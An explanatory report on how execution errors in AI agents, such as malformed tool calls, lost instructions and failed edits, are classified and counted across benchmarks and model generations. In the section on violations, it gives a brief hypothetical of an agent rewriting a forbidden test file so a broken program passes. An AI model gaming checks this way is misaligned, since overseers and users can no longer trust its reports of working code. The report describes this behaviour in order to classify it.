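# Execution errors in AI agents: whether they have declined across model generations, and what failures remain

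## What an execution error is and how errors are counted

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It reads the situation, acts through a tool, and reads the result, repeating these steps until it finishes the task or stops without finishing. People use agents to write and repair software, search the web, fill in forms, and book travel.

AI agents sometimes fail because the model misreads the problem or chooses a bad plan. At other times the plan is sound but the agent carries it out incorrectly. For example, it may send a command that the receiving software cannot read, click just beside a button, or lose an instruction that arrived early in a long job. Failures of this second kind are usually called execution errors. It is natural to guess that newer models make fewer of them, but checking this requires deciding which failures count as execution errors and establishing what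 total a published figure is a fraction of.

### One edit, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The software around the model, known as the harness, puts the user's request and a list of available tools into a prompt. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness runs any tool call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop repeats until the model responds with a message. One request can lead to hundreds of calls.

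A small case appears in Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, part of the developer documentation for the company's Claude models. A user reports a syntax error in primes.py, a short Python program that lists prime numbers. Claude's first call asks to view the file, and the harness sends back the text with line numbers. Line 19, which opens a loop, lacks its final colon, so Python refuses to run the program. Claude then calls the editing tool with these arguments:

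```
{
  "command": "str_replace",
  "new_str": "    for num in range(2, limit + 1):",
  "old_str": "    for num in range(2, limit + 1)",
  "path": "primes.py"
}
```

The harness finds the old text, swaps in the new, and reports one successful replacement. Claude explains the fix, and the run ends after two calls with no errors.

At this point, that block is only text. Ronacher (2026) points out in *Better Models* that a model writes its tool calls in a format it learned in training, and that the harness has to interpret the output. Something can go wrong at four points between the text and a working program.

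The harness must first parse the text, that is, recover its structure. Leave out one closing quotation mark and there is nothing to run.

The call must then match the schema, which describes the arguments a tool accepts and their form. Ronacher found that Claude Opus 4.8, working in a coding agent named Pi, sometimes ended an otherwise correct edit with a made-up argument, such as "requireUnique" or "matchCase". In the invalid calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct to the byte. Pi rejected the calls because the schema had no such arguments, and prompted the model to retry. A malformed call is one that fails at parsing or at the schema check.

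A well-formed call can still fail when the tool runs. Anthropic's editing tool requires the text being replaced to match the file exactly, including spaces and indentation. It finds no match if a single space is missing, and it returns an error requesting more context if the phrase occurs three times. Some failures at this stage have nothing to do with the agent's skill, such as when the user lacks permission to write to the file or a weather service is down. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* has developers mark a missing argument and an unavailable server with the same error flag, so a count of flags includes both the agent's mistakes and failures it didn't cause.

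Finally, a call can succeed and still fail the task. Suppose Claude had typed a semicolon where the colon belongs. The call would parse, fit the schema and match the file, and the harness would report success, but the program would not run. Anthropic recommends a syntax check after each edit, which would catch the semicolon but not an edit that adds the colon and drops the "+ 1". That version is valid Python, and the harness would log no error, but it stops one number short of the limit. The program's own main function would still print the correct list, because it uses a limit of 100, which is not a prime.

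Failures at the first three places usually come back to the model as an error message, and the model can try again. According to Anthropic, Claude retries an invalid request two or three times before it apologises to the user. A run, meaning one attempt by an agent at one task, can therefore succeed even if a call within it fails.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The vocabulary for sorting these cases comes from the study of human accidents, mostly from the psychologist James Reason. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, describes how the work began. One afternoon in the early 1970s, Reason was making tea while a cat howled for food, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. His plan to feed the cat and brew the tea was fine, but he made a mistake in carrying it out.

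Reason calls a failure a slip or a lapse when the plan is adequate but the actions do not go as planned, which makes it a failure of execution. When the actions follow the plan but the plan is inadequate, he calls it a mistake. *To Err is Human* (2000), the Institute of Medicine's report on patient safety, explains that an observer can see a slip, such as turning the wrong knob, but not a lapse, such as failing to recall something. A doctor who means to write 1 mg but writes 10 mg has made a slip, while one who prescribes the wrong drug because the diagnosis was wrong has made a mistake. The report adds that slips are not necessarily minor, since patients die from both slips and mistakes.

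Reason added violations after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, where operators knowingly broke safe operating procedures to finish a test. Reason's chapter *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* describes most violations as deliberate but not malevolent, meaning that the person intends to break the rule but not to cause the harm that sometimes follows.

All four have counterparts among agents. The stray "requireUnique" is a slip: the agent produced the right edit and spoiled the form.

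A lapse can occur when an agent loses an earlier instruction. A user might ask at the start for a full round of tests before the agent finishes. Hundreds of calls later, the conversation nearly fills the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. The harness then replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, which engineers call compaction. Bolin describes this step as automatic in Codex. If the summary omits the request, the agent may finish without testing anything, with no failed call and no error in the log.

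A mistake can also produce a well-formed call. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), a proposal for the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to tools), gives the example of a flight-booking tool. The user names a day and a month, and the model assumes the year is 2024 when it is 2025, so it sends a correctly formatted date in the past. The schema can require two digits, two digits and four digits, but it can't require a future date. The model sent the date it meant to send, but it was wrong about the year.

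In one example of a violation, a user forbids any change to the test files. The agent restates the ban in its own notes, fails to get the program working, and then rewrites a test so that the broken program passes.

In this report, an "execution error" is a slip or a lapse, such as a malformed call, a syntax error, a misclick, a wrong output format or lost context. The term excludes mistakes of judgement, in which an agent does what it intended but acts on a wrong belief or plan, and deliberate departures, in which it knowingly breaks a rule.

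These definitions depend on intention, which is an awkward concept to apply to a language model, but *To Err is Human* insists that error has no meaning without it. One solution is to use the categories only as labels for behaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which sorts agents' errors by function in a similar way, does this explicitly. Its categories describe observable flaws in what an agent does, and it doesn't claim that the agent has a human-like mind. "Intention" can then mean the agent's aim as shown in the transcript, the step-by-step record of a run. In Ronacher's cases, the correct replacement text is good evidence of that aim. The dropped "+ 1" is harder to classify because the label depends on what the agent had written before the edit. It was a slip if the agent had just written that it would add a colon and change nothing else, but a mistake if the agent had argued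 that the loop ran one number too far. If the agent had written nothing, we can only guess which it was.

Human errors can be hard to classify too. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, warns that some errors don't fit a single category, and that observers often interpret mistakes caused by poor training as violations. Tests for intent in AI agents exist, but they need more evidence than the failed action alone.

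Published studies also classify errors differently. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses "Execution Failure" only for runtime errors, which stop a tool or command while it is running, and counts "Context Miss" and failures to follow instructions as reasoning errors. Under Reason's scheme, a forgotten instruction is a lapse, which is an execution error. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, lists seven tool-use errors from an earlier benchmark. Invented function names, wrong argument names, wrong argument types and invalid formatting are all malformed calls. Wrong argument values and missing calls could equally come from a wrong belief, as the flight date did, and a repeated call could be either a lapse or a bad plan. A total for "tool-use errors" is therefore not a total for execution errors, and two studies can report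 very different numbers for the same runs.

### Three measures

Suppose the labels are settled. There are still three different figures that a study might report.

Errors per call is the number of errors divided by the number of tool calls the agent made. Errors per run is usually the proportion of all runs with at least one error. The failure share is the proportion of failed runs that someone has attributed to execution errors.

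A simple formula leads from the first figure to the second. If each call goes wrong with probability r, it goes right with probability 1 − r. If the calls are independent, so that an error on one makes an error on the next neither more nor less likely, then n calls in a row all go right with probability (1 − r)^n. The chance of at least one error in the run is what remains:

1 − (1 − r)^n

Over 200 calls, an error rate of 2% per call gives about a 98% chance of at least one error. That chance doesn't fall in proportion to the error rate, so halving the rate to 1% only lowers the chance to about 87%. At 0.1% per call, it is about 18%.

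The share of runs that contain an error depends on run length as much as on the error rate per call. An older model might err on 2% of calls in tasks of 50 calls, and a newer one on 0.5% of calls in tasks of 200. The newer model errs a quarter as often per call, but about 63% of its runs contain an error, compared with about 64% of the older model's. People who use agents for ever longer jobs may therefore see no improvement, even when a benchmark of single calls shows a large one. Albayaydh and colleagues find, across the papers they review, that failure compounds non-linearly as tasks get longer. Independent errors at a constant rate would produce that pattern, but so would agents that lose track of the task as the context fills up, which those papers also report.

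The formula's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent. Ronacher could not reproduce the made-up arguments with a fresh one-line request to edit a file, but when he continued one user's session, the model got around 20% of its calls wrong. Errors like these come in clusters. Suppose one run in ten has a 20% error rate per call and the other nine have no errors. If each run has 200 calls, the average error rate is 2% per call, and the formula again predicts errors in 98% of runs, when the true figure is 10%. The share of runs with errors therefore has to be counted directly, because it can't be worked out from the average per-call rate alone.

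It is also unclear what counts as one error. Until the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol accepted fredericbarthelet's proposal, the specification was ambiguous about how to report rejected arguments. A developer could report a flight date in the past as either a protocol error or a tool execution error, so the same event could be counted as either type. Client software caught protocol errors without passing the reason on to the model, and the code editor Cursor typically sent the same bad request three times. When the model received the reason, it could correct the date on its second try. A single mistaken date therefore counts as three failed calls if the model doesn't receive the reason, and one if it does. Software can also lower the count without any change in the model. Constrained decoding, for instance, blocks ill-formed text while the model is generating it.

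The failure share has a different problem, because it is a share of failed runs, and the number of failed runs differs between models. The table below shows this with invented numbers for two comparisons, each with 100 runs per model. The per-run rate here counts only runs that failed because of an execution error, not runs that recovered from one.

| Comparison | Model | Failed runs | Failed through an execution error | Failure share | Error rate per run |
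|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Older | 80 | 40 | 50% | 40% |
| A | Newer | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10% |
| B | Older | 50 | 20 | 40% | 20% |
| B | Newer | 80 | 20 | 25% | 20% |

In comparison A, execution errors cause a quarter as many failed runs in the newer model as in the older one. Their share of all failures stays the same because every other kind of failure fell by the same proportion, so someone who saw only the share would conclude that nothing had improved. In comparison B, execution errors cause as many failed runs as before. Other failures doubled from 30 to 60, perhaps because the newer model faced harder tasks, so the share of execution errors fell from 40% to 25%. That drop could be mistaken for progress.

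A researcher who collects and labels only failed transcripts can calculate only the share of failures that are execution errors. Calculating the rate of execution errors also requires the total number of runs the agent attempted, including successful ones.

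## Counting malformed tool calls and format failures

Malformed calls are the easiest execution errors to count, because a program can test whether a call parses and fits the schema, so nobody has to guess the agent's intent. But the count can range from zero to more than half of all runs, depending on how strict the test is and what happens after a call fails it.

### Five ways for a run to end

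*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 language models in eight environments, including a command line, a database, a card game and a simulated house. Each run received one of five labels based on how it ended. "Completed" meant the run ended normally, whether or not the answer was right. "Invalid format" meant the output did not follow the required layout. "Invalid action" meant the layout was right but the environment did not allow the action. A fourth label covered runs that used up their turns or got stuck repeating themselves, and a fifth covered runs that exceeded the model's context window. The table gives the percentage of runs with each label.

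| Environment | Completed | Invalid format | Invalid action | Turn limit | Context limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 | 0.1 |
| Database | 37.9 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 2.0 |
| Card game | 51.2 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 3.5 |
| Household | 13.1 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 | 0.7 |
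| Web shopping | 54.9 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 0.0 |
| Web browsing | 56.6 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 35.0 | 0.0 |

Invalid format ended 53.3% of database runs and no operating-system runs. The same models did both tasks, so they can't be the whole reason for the difference. The database check was strict and allowed no retry. The model had to write the label "Action: Operation" and then its database command in a code block. In one run, GPT-4 was asked to change the capacity recorded for a sports team. It explained how such a command works and showed a generic template, but left out the label and the real command. Liu and colleagues suspect that models fall back on layouts they learned in training.

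In the same environment, a missing label could end a run, but a faulty database command only used up a turn. For example, Claude 2 left out the quotation marks that the database needs around names containing spaces. The database returned a syntax error, Claude fixed one name, got a second error, fixed the other and got its answer on the third attempt.

In the household environment, the usual error was an action outside the permitted list. But the 64.1% counts only runs that ended this way, and a run could continue after an invalid action. In one run, GPT-4 wrote that it had failed to find a bar of soap instead of choosing a permitted action. The environment returned a message that nothing had happened, and GPT-4 kept looking, found the soap on the countertop and completed the task.

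Most unfinished runs hit the turn limit. Among commercial models, 24.9% of runs ended this way, 6.0% ended because of an invalid format and 4.6% because of an invalid action. For open models, the figures were 36.9%, 10.4% and 13.6%. Even in 2023, format errors accounted for a minority of unfinished runs, except in a few environments.

A later rerun suggests that the required layout accounted for part of the database figure. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the database tasks and the scoring rule but had models send structured tool calls instead of labelled text. GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, and Llama-2-70B's from 13.0% to 55.5%. Zhu and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain mainly to fewer parsing failures, but they also changed the prompts and the rest of the harness, so the layout may not explain all of it. Even so, comparing the old 53.3% with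 a new model's score on structured calls would count the change of interface as progress in the model.

### Rejecting a call or running it anyway

A strict check rejects some calls whose meaning is clear. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) measures the effect by scoring the same runs in two ways. The experimenters had altered the tools, in one case by merging several into one, and models often kept calling the old names. Strict scoring rejected those calls, while lenient scoring executed each as the original action it stood for. With the merged tool, lenient scoring raised the success rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B by 69 percentage points and that of Qwen2.5-14B by 15.

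Accepting off-schema calls doesn't always help. On another variant, Qwen2.5-14B scored 13 points higher when the harness rejected these calls and let it retry. Running a call as written presumably also carries out any other mistakes in it.

A harness can check for more than a bad schema. *SWE-agent* (2024) describes a coding agent whose harness checks every edit with a linter, a program that finds mistakes in code without running it. If an edit introduces a serious error, such as bad indentation, the harness discards the edit and prompts the model to try again. With GPT-4 Turbo as the model, 1,185 of 2,294 runs (51.7%) had at least one failed edit.

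Some of these errors were counted only because the linter caught them. Without it, the harness would have saved the broken code and logged a successful edit. The linter raised the error count, but the agent also solved more tasks with it, 18.0% of a 300-task subset compared with 15.0% without.

The order of the checks also affects the error counts. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) tests very small models, with fewer than two billion parameters, and stops checking each call at the first error. Of 658 failures, 588 occurred at the first stage, where the evaluator tries to recover JSON, a standard text format for structured data. It attributed only three to a wrong value. A call that was unreadable and also named the wrong city would appear only among the 588, so the low number of wrong values is not evidence that these models usually get values right.

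In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), constrained decoding raised the share of valid calls from the model Qwen3-8B by 15.5 percentage points, but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. This suggests that roughly a third of the malformed calls it fixed were otherwise correct. Constrained decoding made no difference to accuracy for the Llama and Mistral models in the same test, whose calls were already all valid.

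### Errors that the agent repairs

When a harness allows retries, the format failure rate depends on whether repaired errors count. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) tests embodied agents, which act in physical or simulated surroundings, and counts a format error when a call is missing, can't be parsed, or breaks the schema. The small model Qwen3-VL-2B made at least one such error in 1,351 of 1,503 runs, or about 90%, but it later produced a valid call in every one of those runs. Counting only runs that never got back to a valid call after an error would lower the rate to zero.

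Both figures are correct, but the zero does not measure the burden of retries. In *SWE-agent*, an attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that chance fell to 57.2% after one failed edit. Some of the drop is probably because harder edits are more likely to fail on both the first try and the second. The authors also used GPT-4o to classify the failed runs on the 300-task subset, and it attributed 23.4% of them to cascades of failed edits. That is about 19% of all runs on the subset, well below the 51.7% of runs on the full set that had any failed edit. GPT-4o agreed with the authors' labels in 87% of the cases they checked by hand.

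*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes an extreme cascade in which an agent tried and failed 183 times to replace text in one file before it reached its cost limit. This run adds 183 failures to a count of failed calls but only one to a count of affected runs.

*The Tool Decathlon* (2025) ran 17 model configurations on 108 long tasks, using 604 tools from real applications. All of the models produced errors when tools ran, but the authors found no significant correlation between the frequency of those errors and overall success. They suggest that error messages may teach a model how a tool behaves. Leading models rarely invented tool names, but the authors think invented names are more likely to hurt the score. Within a given model, though, runs with tool errors usually succeeded less often than runs without, so error counts are more useful for judging a single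 run than for ranking models.

### Calls that never happen

A program that checks each call an agent makes can't detect missing calls unless it also has a list of the calls the task required.

*ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 150 queries, with human annotations of the calls that would answer each one. The seven error types that Albayaydh and colleagues list come from this paper. Four of them are malformed calls, detectable from the tool descriptions alone: invalid formats and incorrect function names, argument names or argument types. For example, one Llama model wrote "releasestart" where the tool expected "startyear", and the model xLAM put quotation marks around True, which turned a yes-or-no value into text.

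When the harness finds a malformed call, it returns an error message to the model, which may list the tools that do exist. Repeated calls are also easy to detect by looking for exact copies. Detecting the remaining two types requires the annotations. An incorrect argument value is a well-formed call with the wrong content, as when a user asked for jokes about food and GPT-3.5 requested jokes about the workplace. Insufficient calls means that the agent stopped too early. For example, when asked for details of a film and where to stream it, GPT-4 looked up the film but not the streaming services. Because a query can have several correct solutions, Kokane and colleagues compare the agent's calls with each one and keep the comparison with the fewest errors.

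Insufficient calls turned out to be the most common error. GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00 for format, meaning no format errors at all, but 0.84 for making enough calls. The scores are not quite error rates per call, however. For each query the formula is

1 − e/N

where e is the number of calls with the error and N is the maximum number of steps the model may take. If a model makes three bad calls out of six and the limit is 20, it scores 0.85, although half of its calls were wrong. A model that stops early therefore looks cleaner than it is.

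In *When Agents Fail to Act*, Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026) show that a missing tool call can easily be mistaken for a malformed one. They gave 14 models 1,980 invoice-processing tasks and sorted the failures into 12 categories, combining four kinds of error with three tools. The most common kind was "not initialized", which they define as a failure to invoke the tool properly because of a malformed call, a wrong name or invalid parameters. They then read 200 sampled failures of three small models. In about 68%, the model had made no call and had replied in prose, sometimes with a payment amount it should have looked up. Only about 32% were malformed calls, so taking the category's definition at face value would overstate malformed calls by a factor of about three.

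Distinguishing malformed calls from missing ones matters for repairs as well as for counting. A stricter schema or a clearer error message may fix a malformed call, but neither helps an agent that never calls a tool. Missing calls are not confined to small models. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests 20 models on 1,000 tasks using real servers built on the Model Context Protocol, finds no tool call in 40.1% of the failed runs of o3 Pro, one of OpenAI's reasoning models.

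### Per-call figures for newer models

The best-known function-calling leaderboard, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, checks whether a model's call matches the expected function and arguments. A wrong city in the arguments lowers the score as much as a missing bracket, so the score doesn't show how many calls were malformed. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, also found that 68.8% of its raw entries had the same tool name and description as another entry, so an average over entries gives some tools far more weight than others. According to *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026), most large benchmarks score only whether the task succeeded and don't report errors per call.

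*MCP-Bench* (2025) is an exception. It gives 20 models the same 104 tasks and 250 tools and computes three rates from the logs:

- **valid tool names**, as a share of all calls
- **schema compliance**, as a share of the calls with valid names
- **execution success**, as a share of all calls

*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) also reports execution failures, but only as a share of schema-valid calls. Its rate therefore excludes malformed calls, which the other study counts as execution failures.

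On *MCP-Bench*, GPT-4o had 98.9% valid tool names and 98.3% schema compliance, compared with 100.0% and 99.3% for GPT-5. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of well-formed calls, so about 2.8% of GPT-4o's calls were malformed and about 0.7% of GPT-5's, a fall of three quarters. Execution success rose from 92.8% to 99.1%, though failures at that stage can also come from wrong values or faulty servers. The malformed rate may not have much further to fall, since it was about 0.8% for OpenAI's o3, which came out a few months before GPT-5, and about 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.

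Equivalent per-call figures for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. *MCP-Atlas* includes models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but it reports the share of failures related to tools (36.7% of about 6,900), not a rate per call. Combining each model's share with its pass rate gives a rate per run. GPT-5.1 failed 49.9% of its tasks, and 50.4% of those failures were tool-related, so about 25% of its runs failed that way. The same calculation gives 7% for GPT-5.4. This category is broader than malformed calls because it includes runs in which the model made no tool call.

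Format errors persist in some newer models, although the evidence is again shares of failures rather than error rates. Zhu and colleagues attribute 37.8% of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures to parsing, even with structured tool calls, and 16.9% of Gemini-3-Flash's. In *MCPGen* (2026), where models write whole programs that call tools, 31.9% of the 743 failures analysed came from arguments that broke a schema. For GPT-5.2, syntax and import errors were more common, at 33% of its failures.

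The fairest comparisons change only the model and keep the tasks, tools and scoring the same. The table below shows six pairs of models compared this way. Percentages can be compared within a row but not between rows, because each study counts something different.

| Source | What the percentage counts | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokane and colleagues | Format errors, out of the steps allowed | GPT-4 Turbo: 0% | GPT-4o: 6% |
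| Huang and colleagues | Tasks that failed through a tool error | GPT-4o: 1.2% | GPT-4.1: 0% |
| Huang and colleagues | Tasks that failed through a tool error | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 2.2% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 0.7% |
| *MCP-Bench* | Malformed calls, out of all calls | GPT-4o: 2.8% | GPT-5: 0.7% |
| *MCP-Bench* | Malformed calls, out of all calls | Llama 3.1 70B: 10.2% | Llama 3.3 70B: 6.7% |
| *MCP-Atlas* | Runs that failed for a tool-related reason | GPT-5.1: 25% | GPT-5.4: 7% |

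Five of the six pairs show a fall. The exception is GPT-4o, which also scored worse than the slightly older GPT-4 Turbo on argument names and on making enough calls. A model's size can matter more than its age. In the invoice tasks, 14.3% of GPT-4.1-nano's runs failed, compared with 0.7% for the older GPT-4o-mini. Within a single generation of Qwen models, the 3-billion-parameter model failed on 86.1% of tasks and the 32-billion-parameter model failed on none. A newer model can also do worse in a particular harness, as Ronacher found when Claude Opus 4.8 made up arguments in its edit calls.

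Many failure rates are not comparable because they measure different things. The 53.3% from AgentBench is the share of runs that ended on a format error, with no retry, while GPT-5's 0.7% is a share of individual calls in runs that could continue. Rates can differ even for the same model. *LiveMCP-101* (2025) reports that malformed parameters are negligible among frontier models but reach 48% for Llama 3.3 70B. On *MCP-Bench*, the same model broke the schema in only 6.2% of calls with a valid tool name. The 48% comes from a classification of failures, whereas the 6.2% also counts successful calls.

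Failed edits are the hardest to compare across the years. Kim, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *CODESTRUCT*, report 0.845 failed edits per task for GPT-5, using a later version of the SWE-agent harness on 500 tasks. This figure is not directly comparable with the 51.7% for GPT-4 Turbo, because an average of 0.845 could mean one failed edit in most runs or dozens in a few. The 2024 figure also counts only edits that the linter rejected, whereas Kim and colleagues searched the logs for the name of the text-replacement command followed by "error" or "fail". That search could also match a successful edit to a line of code containing the word "error". They name missing or duplicated text as the typical causes of failure, yet report that no error message for either appeared in the logs.

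Comparisons within the study are more reliable because it used a similar search for every model. Qwen3-8B had 14.2 failed edits per task, about 17 times as many as GPT-5. When agents could edit a function by its name instead of reproducing its text exactly, GPT-5's failed edits per task fell from 0.845 to 0.103. Those of the smaller GPT-5-nano rose from 0.911 to 1.093, even though the share of tasks it solved doubled from 19.6% to 40.4%. GPT-5-nano had often stopped without changing any code when it used the old tool. It attempted more edits with the new one, so it had more chances to fail.

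## Separating the model's skill from the software around it

Switching GPT-5 to a different editing tool cut its failed edits by nearly 90%. Other software can lower error counts less visibly, and AI companies have added a lot of it since 2023. So a fall in malformed calls may come partly from better models and partly from the programs that generate, repair and pass on the calls.

### Blocking the wrong token

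A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running the model picks one according to those probabilities. In constrained decoding, the software first rules out every token that would break the required format.

Take a simplified edit tool. Its schema requires two text fields, oldText and newText, and allows no others. The model has written this much of a call:

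```
{"oldText": "limit + 1)", "newText": "limit + 1):"
```

It has just closed the last quotation mark. Leaving aside spaces and line breaks, JSON permits two things here: a closing brace, which ends the object, or a comma, which starts another field. The schema permits only the brace, because both fields are already there and it has no third. Suppose the model gives the brace a probability of 78%, the comma 20% and everything else 2%. The software sets the comma and everything else to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 100%, so the brace becomes certain. In general, if A is the set of permitted tokens and p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the new probability of a permitted token is

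p(t) / (sum of p(a) over all a in A)

and every other token gets zero.

The permitted set changes from step to step. After the closing quotation mark of oldText, the software would have required a comma, because newText was still to come. Inside a quoted value, it permits almost anything.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how the company does this for real schemas. OpenAI converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can describe nested structures. After each token, it recalculates which tokens may come next. Simpler methods can fail to match brackets in deeply nested data. Preparing the grammar usually takes under ten seconds the first time a developer uses a schema, and up to a minute for a complicated one.

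### What the guarantee covers

Constrained decoding guarantees the form of a call but not the correctness of its contents. In the *primes.py* example, it would allow a semicolon in place of the colon, because both are legal characters inside a quoted string.

Constraining the model's output can also hide errors. One of OpenAI's examples is a database tool with a required field for the sort order, which must be ascending or descending. The user asks for last May's orders that arrived late and says nothing about sorting. Without the constraint, the model might leave the field out, and a schema check would count the call as malformed. With it, the model has to choose an order, and the call passes the check whichever it picks.

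Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that expects a whole number of passengers. Without strict mode, Claude might send the word "two" or the text "2". With strict mode, according to the page, the call always contains the number 2. This overstates the guarantee, because the grammar ensures only that the value is a whole number, and Claude could still send 3.

OpenAI says even the form of a call isn't guaranteed if the model declines an unsafe request in plain words or the output hits a length limit before the call is complete. At launch, the feature also didn't cover parallel calls.

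### How much came from the model in 2024

OpenAI's announcement is rare in separating the effect of training from that of constrained decoding. On the company's test of complicated schemas, the June 2023 model gpt-4-0613 matched the schema less than 40% of the time. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o reached 93% through training alone and 100% with constrained decoding.

The newer model cut the failure rate from over 60% to 7%, and the constraint then cut it to zero. The model therefore accounts for at least 88% of the improvement on this test. The test favours the model, though, because OpenAI wrote it and had trained the model specifically to follow complicated schemas.

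OpenAI offered the same constraint for tool calls on gpt-4-0613. With it switched on, both models should produce almost no malformed calls, so counting those calls would not show the large difference in their skill. The opposite error is to compare the old model without the constraint to the new one with it, and attribute the whole fall from 60% to better models.

Comparisons of Claude models across 2025 and 2026 have the same problem. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* introduced strict tool use as a public beta in November 2025, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic's current documentation, whose examples use Claude Opus 5.5, still presents it as a setting that developers turn on. AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models* and Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* describe the same setting for models on those companies' services. Developers set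 it separately for each tool, so a single run can mix constrained and unconstrained calls.

### Repairs after the call arrives

A harness can also accept a bad call and fix it. Ronacher examined the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and found a long list of such repairs. Its edit tool expects fields named file_path, old_string and new_string. Suppose Claude sends this instead:

```
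{
  "path": "primes.py",
  "old_str": "limit + 1)",
  "new_str": "limit + 1):",
  "requireUnique": true
}
```

All three required field names in the edit call are wrong, and the call includes a fourth field that the schema doesn't have. Claude Code accepts "path", "old_str" and "new_str" as aliases and drops the field it doesn't recognise, so the edit goes through and a transcript of the run would show a success. A harness that enforced the schema strictly would log a failure for the same call.

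Claude Code also converts values to the expected type and repairs broken character codes. If tool-call markup leaks into the text meant for the user, Claude Code records the event and prompts the model to try again. Anthropic has kept adding retries. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), an April release made one display mode retry once when Claude answers in plain text instead of a structured message.

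Other harnesses make similar repairs. Pi's *Changelog* (2026) describes a hook, added in March, that lets a tool rewrite the model's arguments before the schema check. Pi's edit tool uses it to accept an older format. OpenClaw's *Agents*, a code change to another open-source agent, adds code to recover malformed arguments. These repairs make sense for users, but anyone who counts errors after the repair will miss the ones the harness fixed and overestimate the model's skill.

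The harness can also create errors. In June 2026, mcavage-docker traced one such case in Docker's agent software (*fix(anthropic): route input_json deltas by content-block index*). Claude Opus had made about 18 tool calls at once, and five of them failed to parse even though Claude had written them correctly. The API sends parallel calls in fragments, and the client kept only one identifier for the call in progress. When fragments of two calls arrived interleaved, the client joined them into one unreadable string and left the other call empty. Each failed call worked when the agent retried it alone, so the fault looked like an occasional model error.

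A fault in the harness can also look like a lapse by the model. In spring 2026 many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) relays Anthropic's finding that three faults in the harness were to blame, not the models. One repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier thinking from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews and automated tests had missed this fault, and Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm its cause.

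### Claude's invented fields

The invented arguments in Ronacher's edit calls are a harder case, because the newer models did worse. Pi's edit tool takes a list called "edits", in which each item holds an oldText and a newText, so one call can make several replacements. In July 2026, Ronacher reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added extra fields to those items, while none of the older Claude models did. Claude Opus 4.5 had adapted exceptionally well to unfamiliar edit tools when it came out.

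The extra names varied from call to call. Besides "requireUnique" and "matchCase", Ronacher saw "id", "kind", "notes", "cost", "children" and "oldText2", among others.

The errors depended heavily on context. They appeared only in some of the sessions where the model had read files, diagnosed a problem and then written an edit several lines long. Ronacher could reproduce them only with transcripts from another user, Petr Baudis. In Baudis's session, removing the model's earlier thinking from the history halved the 20% failure rate, and turning on strict mode ended the failures.

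The 20% comes from a session that Ronacher used because it showed the fault, so it isn't an estimate of how often Opus 4.8 fails in Pi. The post also doesn't give the number of trials. The comparisons within the session are more informative, because the model and the task stayed the same while one setting changed.

Strict mode's success is also consistent with where the calls went wrong. By the end of an edit, the model may have written several hundred tokens of code inside a quoted string. It then closes the quotation mark and has to choose between a brace and a comma, as in the simplified example above. Strict mode blocks the comma that would begin the invented fields.

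Ronacher hypothesizes that newer models choose the comma more often because of how they were trained. AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever earned a reward. If Anthropic trained its newer models in Claude Code or something close to it, a call with a stray field would still complete the task and earn the reward, so nothing would discourage the stray field. Claude Code's edit tool also has an optional last field, called replace_all, and Ronacher guesses that the newer models learned that an edit may end with one extra field. Pi's tool has no such field, so the model makes up a plausible name each time.

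Some evidence supports this hypothesis. Claude Code is forgiving, and the name is new each time, as the hypothesis predicts. But outsiders can't see Anthropic's training environments, as Ronacher acknowledges, and the hypothesis doesn't explain why removing earlier thinking would halve the error rate.

In a response to the post, Willison notes that OpenAI also trains its models to use a particular editing tool, called apply_patch. Yet Ronacher tried all the available Codex models except version 5.6 in Pi and found no such regression, so training on one tool is not enough to produce the fault. The fault may also require a forgiving harness, or the Codex models may avoid it because of how their output is decoded. OpenAI's published format for its open-weight models includes a marker that a JSON call is coming, which software can use to switch on constrained decoding. If the Codex models work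 in a similar way, the software may be part of the reason they showed no regression.

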